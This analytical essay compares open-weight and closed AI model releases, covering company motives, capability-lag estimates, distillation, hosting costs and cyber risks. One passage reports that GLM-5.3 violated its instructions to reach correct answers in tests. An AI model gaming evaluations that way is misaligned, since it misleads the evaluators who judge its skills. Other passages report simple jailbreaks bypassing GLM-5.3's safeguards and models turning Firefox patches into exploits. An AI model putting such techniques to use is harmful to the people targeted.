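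But safety alone doesn't explain why OpenAI chose to release an open model weaker than GPT-5. As described earlier, gpt-oss nearly matched OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. If safety had determined how far the open model trailed, one might expect a larger gap in biology than in ordinary tasks. OpenAI could reply that neither model was dangerous enough for the difference to matter. Still, the open model's weaker general performance protected OpenAI's sales more clearly than its slightly lower biology score protected the public.

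Regulation had little visible influence on the release of gpt-oss. The EU's duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025. OpenAI would have had until August 2027 to comply if it had released gpt-oss four days earlier, so it was evidently not rushing to avoid the duties. California had not yet enacted SB 53. The Trump administration's plan promoting open models came out two weeks before gpt-oss, too late to have prompted a project that OpenAI had announced in March. Administration officials might have encouraged the company privately earlier, but the DeepSeek explanation doesn't depend on that.

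The release probably cost OpenAI little revenue. Customers who wanted its best model still had to pay for GPT-5, while gpt-oss gave the company something to offer those who wanted their own copy and might otherwise have chosen a Chinese model. Competition is therefore the best explanation for the timing, though safety testing caused some of the delay. This explanation would be weaker if OpenAI had an internal plan for an open model before R1 came out, or if it had a stronger open model ready and withheld it because of a test result.

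### Alibaba's closed and open Qwen models

Alibaba began to keep more of its models closed after becoming the world's most popular source of open models. In April 2026, Catherine Thorbecke reported in a Taipei Times column that Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for more than half of all open-model downloads worldwide. Alibaba had just released its third proprietary model. It withheld the weights of its strongest Qwen 3.6 model, and later those of Qwen 3.7, but its earlier open models remained available.

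Thorbecke suggests that Alibaba was seeking to offset its costs after reorganising its research team. Chinese developers had been competing on price, and a company can escape that competition by charging for a model nobody else can host. This agrees with Webster's point about Alibaba's cloud business. Alibaba also had less to gain from publicity than Moonshot or MiniMax, since developers worldwide already knew Qwen.

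Alibaba changed direction that summer. On 19 July, it said it would publish Qwen3.8, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. Three weeks later, Reuters listed Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) also listed Qwen3.8 among the most capable open models in September.

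According to The Strategist, Alibaba probably made the promise because President Xi Jinping had just praised "open source and openness" at a conference in Shanghai. The dates fit, and a Chinese company has good reason to take such a speech seriously. But The Strategist notes that the slogan covers much more than model weights, including software and chip designs. In a statement, the chair of a meeting at the same conference also asked governments to respect companies' "independent choices" about matters such as intellectual property. Alibaba could therefore probably have kept Qwen 3.8 closed without defying anyone.

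Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 a few days before Alibaba's promise explains the change at least as well. A closed Qwen 3.8 would have had to compete with a free model that was nearly as capable as the best American models. Alibaba could also earn money from open weights by collecting the royalties it seeks from companies that host its models. Qwen3.8-Max has more than 2 trillion parameters, so few customers can run it themselves. Most will depend on a host that may owe Alibaba royalties.

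Fear of future regulation could also have encouraged the release. Alibaba attended meetings, reported on 7 July, at which Chinese officials discussed restricting open releases. A company that expects a restriction has a reason to publish before it takes effect, but there is no direct evidence that Alibaba reasoned this way. On 21 July, the US Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese models, slightly too late to have influenced the release.

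The need for revenue best explains why Alibaba closed its models, and competition and political encouragement together best explain why it opened Qwen 3.8. Safety seems less important, because the accounts of both decisions focus on money and politics. Alibaba's next few releases would provide more evidence. If it openly releases a new flagship model when no politician has recently praised openness and no competitor has just released a better model, neither competition nor political encouragement will look like a sufficient explanation. Records of what officials told Alibaba in July would be even better evidence.

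A company may also have several motives at once. The Strategist reports that, according to technicians at Moonshot, their research team favoured open models, which allowed them to build more, while the marketing team wanted the larger revenue from closed ones. If Alibaba's staff are similarly divided, a change of policy might reflect which group had more influence at the time.

### Keeping the strongest model closed

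AI Frontiers described the practice at OpenAI and Meta in 2025 as "open source behind the frontier, closed source at the cutting edge". The later releases mostly follow this pattern.

| Date | Company | Weights published | Kept closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss | GPT-5 |
| First half of 2026 | Alibaba | Earlier Qwen models remained available | Strongest Qwen 3.6 model, then Qwen 3.7 |
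| August 2026 | Meta | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark 1.2 |
| Summer 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | No stronger Qwen model known |
| October 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark Open | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full |

Qwen3.8-Max is the clearest exception in the table. It is also a departure for Alibaba, which had sold Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, only as a hosted service. Alibaba may have a better model that it hasn't announced, but so may every other developer. Llama 3.1 405B was an earlier exception, since it was Meta's largest model at the time.

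AI Frontiers predicted that only companies with another lucrative business would be willing to publish frontier models without a direct return, and perhaps only for a time. Meta fits the prediction well, since it could pay for Llama from advertising and stopped publishing its best models after about two years. Moonshot fits less well because it published K3 without a comparable business of its own. However, Alibaba's investment gives it some of the same financial protection.

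Laws are unlikely to be the common cause, because the three companies adopted this practice under very different legal conditions. OpenAI followed it before any American state had a law on frontier models. Meta adopted it after California and New York had passed laws that treat open and closed models almost alike, and Alibaba did so under Chinese rules that mainly cover public services. Commercial motives are a more plausible explanation, because the strongest model usually earns the most wherever its developer is based.

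Safety concerns could also produce the same pattern in every country, because developers know least about the risks of their newest models. Release dates don't easily separate safety concerns from commercial motives. Once someone else has released an equally capable model, a company concerned about marginal risk can publish its own more comfortably, but the model is also harder to sell. Meta published Muse Spark three months after K3 came out, which fits either explanation.

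A company that withheld a dangerous model with few customers would have a stronger claim to be acting on safety, because publishing the model would cost it almost nothing. Withholding a harmless model that earns a lot would instead suggest a commercial motive. Outsiders can seldom identify either case, because companies publish their safety results selectively and rarely report revenue for each model.

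## How quickly and how widely capabilities spread

When a company like Meta keeps its strongest model closed, somebody else usually publishes an equally good open model within a few months. Laws and funding can change how long that takes and who is able to use the open model when it arrives.

### Estimates of the capability lag

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

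AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that a data analyst might manage to ones that usually need a decade's experience in computer security. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

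Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score of general AI capability. Epoch estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or about four months, since January 2026. The website Tech Jacks Solutions gives the 90% interval as 7 to 11 points.

The scores of individual models are much less certain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April, scored 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of GPT-5, which was eight months older, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi. The lag is less uncertain than that interval suggests, because errors that affect every model alike cancel out in a comparison. Still, a single model's score is too uncertain to give a precise figure.

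Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a different index and a simpler method, which counts the days since a public closed model first reached the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed and no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December.

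In April, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it compared GLM-5.2 with a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. In October, Barry reported Epoch's estimate for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
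|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on long attacks |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
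| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

A lag of a few months matters more for some work than for other work. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the longest task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete half the time. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to put the lag at about 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so at any moment they can handle tasks longer by a factor of

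2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the best closed model can manage a 12-hour job, the best open model can manage a job of about seven hours. The lag matters for a ten-hour job, which only the closed model can manage, but not for a two-hour job, which both can.

It is unclear whether open models are catching up with closed ones. AISI found a shrinking lag in hacking, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the general lag had widened slightly since October 2025, when it was about three months. Mozilla's figures support AISI's view, since the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. I could only guess at next year's lag from such figures, because one strong release can change them by a month or two.

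### Why benchmarks can mislead

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models lag closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. A likely reason for the difference is that developers can train a model on questions like those in a public test, either deliberately or because the questions have spread across the web. If open-weight developers do this more than closed developers, public benchmarks make the gap look smaller than it is.

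A model can also reach the right answer by violating its instructions, as GLM-5.3 did in tests by the security company Irregular (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). An evaluator who checks only the answers would credit such a model with a skill it may not have.

Comparisons over several years are also difficult because models eventually get nearly everything right on an old test. SemiAnalysis therefore uses different benchmarks for each period and sets the best score in each to 100. On this scale, Llama 2 scored 40 when GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76, and by December 2024 DeepSeek-V3 had roughly matched GPT-4o. The scale shows how open models compared with other models of the same period, but not how much open models improved over time.

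Averages can also hide weaknesses in particular skills. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a much larger gap in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. The two institutes tested models on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. The best closed models were able to run an attacker's code on the target, the most serious outcome, for an average of 20 flaws, while K3 did so for none. In the simulated network attack AISI had used before, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes call these results preliminary, and they ran fewer tests on K3 than on other models.

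The institutes also switched off the closed models' safeguards for the test, which is the right way to measure ability. But the public gets these models with safeguards on, and they may refuse the same task. For work that closed models refuse, the best model available may be an open one that is months behind.

Finally, every estimate above compares models that the public can use. Closed developers have stronger models that they haven't released, so the estimates understate how far open developers are behind the true frontier. The measured lag can also shrink only because a closed developer waits to release a model.

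### A 30-day delay to a closed release

Suppose a closed developer finishes a model on day 0, an open-weight developer would publish an equally good one on day 120, and the White House review holds back the closed model for 30 days. The effect of the delay depends on what the open-weight developer needs from the closed model.

| | Closed release | Open release | Public lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Day 0 | Day 120 | 120 days |
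| Delay, and the open developer trains independently | Day 30 | Day 120 | 90 days |
| Delay, and the open developer needs 120 days to distil the released model | Day 30 | Day 150 | 120 days |
| Delay, and the open developer trains independently but needs 60 days of distillation at the end | Day 30 | Day 120 | 90 days |

The review also delays an open developer that depends entirely on distillation, so everyone outside the review waits a month longer. In the last row, the open developer doesn't need the closed model's answers until day 60. A 30-day delay therefore makes no difference to it, but a 90-day delay would push its release to day 150.

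If the American accusations about K3 are true, Moonshot probably resembles the last row, since Fable 5 could have helped mainly in the final stages of training. Z.ai may depend more on distillation, since one source said American defences against it had delayed GLM-5.5. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 was so much weaker at exploits. This could be because closed models refuse to write exploits for the public, leaving distillers few examples to learn from. If so, a closed developer's safeguards would slow the spread of hacking skills more than a review does.

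Defenders use the better, closed model to find and fix security flaws before the open release. As the table shows, under independent training the review cuts the time they have for this from 120 days to 90. The order gives trusted partners access only after the government's 30 days, so even they lose a month, unless officials find the most serious flaws themselves and warn the people who can fix them.

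### Downloads, derivative models and traffic

Public data on the use of open models come mainly from downloads, derivative models and marketplace traffic. In April, Qwen models made up more than half of open-model downloads worldwide. A download count rises whenever a computer fetches the files, so an automated system that fetches a small model every hour can add more to the count than a bank that downloads a large model once and uses it for a million customers. ByteDance's video-captioning model was the most downloaded on Hugging Face in late 2025, but few people would call it the most important. The count also leaves out everyone who uses an open model through a hosted service.

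Counting derivative models, such as fine-tuned versions, gives a better idea of which models developers build on. ByteDance's captioning model, which is built on Qwen, would count as a derivative. But public counts include only published derivatives, so they miss the customised Qwen models that Airbnb runs for its guests. They also include experiments that hobbyists uploaded and forgot.

Traffic data usually comes from the marketplace OpenRouter. Mozilla's report shows that a DeepSeek model became the most requested model there on 3 August 2026, ending Google's 51-week lead. August was the first month in which an open model led. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens that month were open-weight, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight.

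OpenRouter's customers are not typical, however. They chose a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they probably care more about price than most. OpenRouter's figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, companies that run open models on their own computers, and the cloud marketplaces that bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Counting tokens also gives the same weight to a cheap email summary and an expensive legal analysis. DeepSeek's first place is good evidence that many developers use open models for routine work, but weak evidence about the overall balance between open and closed models.

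A survey by Mozilla and the research company SlashData fills some gaps in the traffic data. Half of the developers used both types of model, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. These shares add up to 100%, so the sample seems to leave out developers who use neither. Open models were used in finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, a finding that is more convincing because Mozilla campaigns for open software. When asked about obstacles, 27% of developers named the cost of computing and 23% the difficulty of deployment, while only 17% said that the models weren't good enough.

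### Free weights and expensive chips

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Developers often compress a model so that each parameter takes up only 4 bits, or half a byte. Even then, the weights need

(2.8 × 10^12) × 4 / 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes

or about 1.4 terabytes of memory. K3 may use only some of its parameters for each token, but it can need any of them next, so all of them have to be within reach of the chips. A good graphics card for a home computer has 32 gigabytes, and it would take 44 of them to hold the weights. Keeping part of the model on a disk is possible but makes it painfully slow.

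Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them can hold K3 and still have room for users' conversations. At November's rental price of $7.19 per chip per hour, the server would cost about $58 an hour, or $500,000 a year. A large company can easily afford that, but a school or a small clinic probably can't. A criminal group that needs the server for a few days can also easily afford to rent it for that long.

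Most people will therefore use K3 through a hosting company, which can watch for misuse and block customers much as a closed developer can. Moonshot also keeps some influence over the hosts. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) explains that the licences for K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open both require a separate agreement from hosting services above a $20 million threshold.

GLM-5.3, the best open model for hacking in Epoch's October estimate, is far easier to run than the largest open model, so its size does much less to protect the public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts it at 320 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs about 160 gigabytes of memory and fits on a single B300 GPU, which rents for about $7 an hour.

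More people can run smaller models, but these models gain new capabilities later. Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, needs only about 15 gigabytes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for home graphics cards match the frontier within a year. A capability may therefore reach companies with their own servers a few months after the closed release and people with a good home computer several months after that.

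### What customers did without Fable 5

There is little public evidence on whether people turned to open models during the 19 days that the June order kept Fable 5 offline. Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Delante's *US government suspends access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that subscribers went back to Claude Opus 4.8. A business that used Fable through the API could have done the same with a small change to its software, without signing a new contract or renting a server.

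A plausible open alternative was available within days. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on long tasks at about half the running cost. But no published usage data seem to show how many Fable customers tried it. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, called the shutdown a warning for business technology leaders, and MarketScale's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* drew similar lessons for companies that treat AI as infrastructure. These articles suggest that some companies were worried, but they aren't evidence that those companies switched.

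June was also a poor test of switching. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have built much around it, and nobody knew how long the suspension would last. DeepSeek rose to first place on OpenRouter a month after Fable returned, and low prices explain that at least as well as the suspension does. Records of what Fable's API customers used between 12 June and 1 July would be much more informative. If most of them moved to Opus 4.8, an order against a single closed model does little to increase the use of open ones. An order against all of a company's models might do much more.

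### How Hugging Face investigated its intrusion

The July attack on Hugging Face is better evidence, because the company said which models it tried. To find out what the intruders had done, its staff needed an AI model to read logs full of real attack commands and malicious code. They first turned to Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but Fortune (2026) reports that these models "refused a large part of that work". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards could not tell whether someone was launching an attack or responding to one.

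Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, where no provider could block its requests. This also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company, according to the Hugging Face report quoted in The Stack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) adds that AI had helped to detect the intrusion.

In this case, a defender under attack got more help from an open model than from stronger closed ones, which supports the claim in July's industry letter that open weights help defenders. The intruders were agents running on OpenAI's closed models, so the attack can't be blamed on open weights.

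This is still only one case, and Hugging Face's business is distributing open models. It had the staff and servers to run GLM-5.2 at short notice, which a hospital might not have. Better access to closed models could also have solved the problem. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let registered organisations use models with fewer restrictions on security work, and a company that registers before an attack may not face the same refusals. But many potential victims won't think of registering in advance, and some won't qualify. Even those that register may prefer not to send stolen passwords to another company during a crisis.

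### Benefits to defenders and evidence of misuse

Tests also provide evidence that open models help defenders. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios. Open models can also cost less to use. In AISI's tests, each task that both models solved reliably cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. A small company that wants to check all of its software may care more about that difference than about a model being a few months behind. Lower prices also benefit attackers.

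People who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards, but attackers may not need to. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so outsiders have good reason to repeat these tests, and the open weights allow them to. The result is consistent with what the two government institutes saw in K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits.

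Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes the most worrying test. The source code of a Firefox security fix can become public before users receive the update. Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for six Firefox releases, and it turned them into working exploits that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. Speed favours the attacker here, because the attacker needs one exploit while the defender has to update millions of computers. Firefox's developers could shorten the gap by shipping fixes sooner after publishing the source code, though they can't make everyone install an update immediately.

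Reports of actual misuse are rarer. In the clearest case, a series of breaches at South Korean banks, the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Nobody has published a count of attacks by type of model, and one would be hard to produce because victims seldom know which model the attacker used.

Closed models can give defenders a head start. In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to vetted organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. In August, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues say can also build complete exploits on its own. The defenders therefore had about four months, or longer if GLM-5.3 is weaker than Mythos Preview, as Epoch's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag may imply. However, attackers could already do some of the same things with earlier open models.

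Z.ai gave defenders a much shorter head start. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Lambert's timeline lists the weights' release under August. EconoTimes reported them as public in October, but they had probably been available for weeks by then. So Z.ai had the model to itself for about two weeks rather than two months, which is too short to explain much of its success in raising prices.

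In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that open models had come close enough to make limits on closed models futile. A month later, K3 failed to run an attacker's code using any of the 41 Chrome flaws, which suggests that his claim was premature. His argument was stronger by the autumn, but only for the abilities of Mythos Preview, not for those of newer closed models.

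Publishing a model whose hacking ability is near the frontier probably helps attackers more than defenders in the first months, because established defenders can often get a closed model that is at least as capable, while closed developers try to keep attackers out. The balance may change once defenders have fixed the flaws that the model can find. It is also different for small organisations and for those in countries that might lose access to American models, because the open model may be the only good one they can count on. Better evidence would come from measuring how long organisations take to install fixes before and after a major open release, and how many attacks succeed against those that haven't installed them.

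### How much rules and money change the timing

The EU's AI Act and the state laws in California and New York probably change these dates very little, because a developer can prepare most of the required documents while it trains and tests the model. The EU's heavier duties for models with systemic risk could add some weeks of testing and might lead a developer to withhold the weights, but no known release has changed for that reason. Fable's users lost 19 days of access because of the June order, and customers of a closed model can lose up to 30 because of the White House review.

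Limits on Chinese models in the United States would mainly affect who uses the best open model. By Raschka's measure, on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. A federal contractor that had to switch from Kimi to Ergo would therefore lose 84 days of progress, though it could avoid that loss by paying for a closed model. People planning attacks would ignore the rule and keep using Kimi.

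China's draft export controls could have a wider effect. The delay should be a matter of days as long as the licences are automatic. If officials began to refuse them, everyone who relies on open weights, including attackers, would lose the same 84 days. The loss might be larger, because American developers also learn from the models that Chinese companies publish. Foreign customers could still use the Chinese models through an API, but on terms that the developer could change.

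Chip controls may matter more than any of these. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing. Raschka's method gives a rough idea of the effect, since a model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. If each Moonshot model starts 64 days behind and remains the best open model until the next one, the average lag over the cycle is

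- with a release every six months: 64 + 183 / 2 ≈ 155 days
- with a release every year: 64 + 365 / 2 ≈ 246 days

That adds about three months. The true effect would be smaller if Z.ai, Alibaba or an American company published a better model in between, and larger if Moonshot's models also started further behind because it had less computing power to train them.

By Raschka's figures, open models have not fallen steadily further behind closed ones, even though closed developers have far more capital. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days in November 2026. Money also doesn't guarantee a small lag. Amazon is much richer than Moonshot, but its open model was nearly three times as far behind as Moonshot's, though Amazon may have had less interest in publishing the best model it could build.

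If open models stay only a few months behind closed ones, investment in closed developers also brings capabilities to users of open models sooner. With a constant four-month lag, money that allowed Anthropic to finish a model six months early would also bring the open equivalent forward by six months. Distillation may be one reason the lag has stayed so short. If the closed developers' new defences against distillation work, their extra capital could begin to lengthen their lead.
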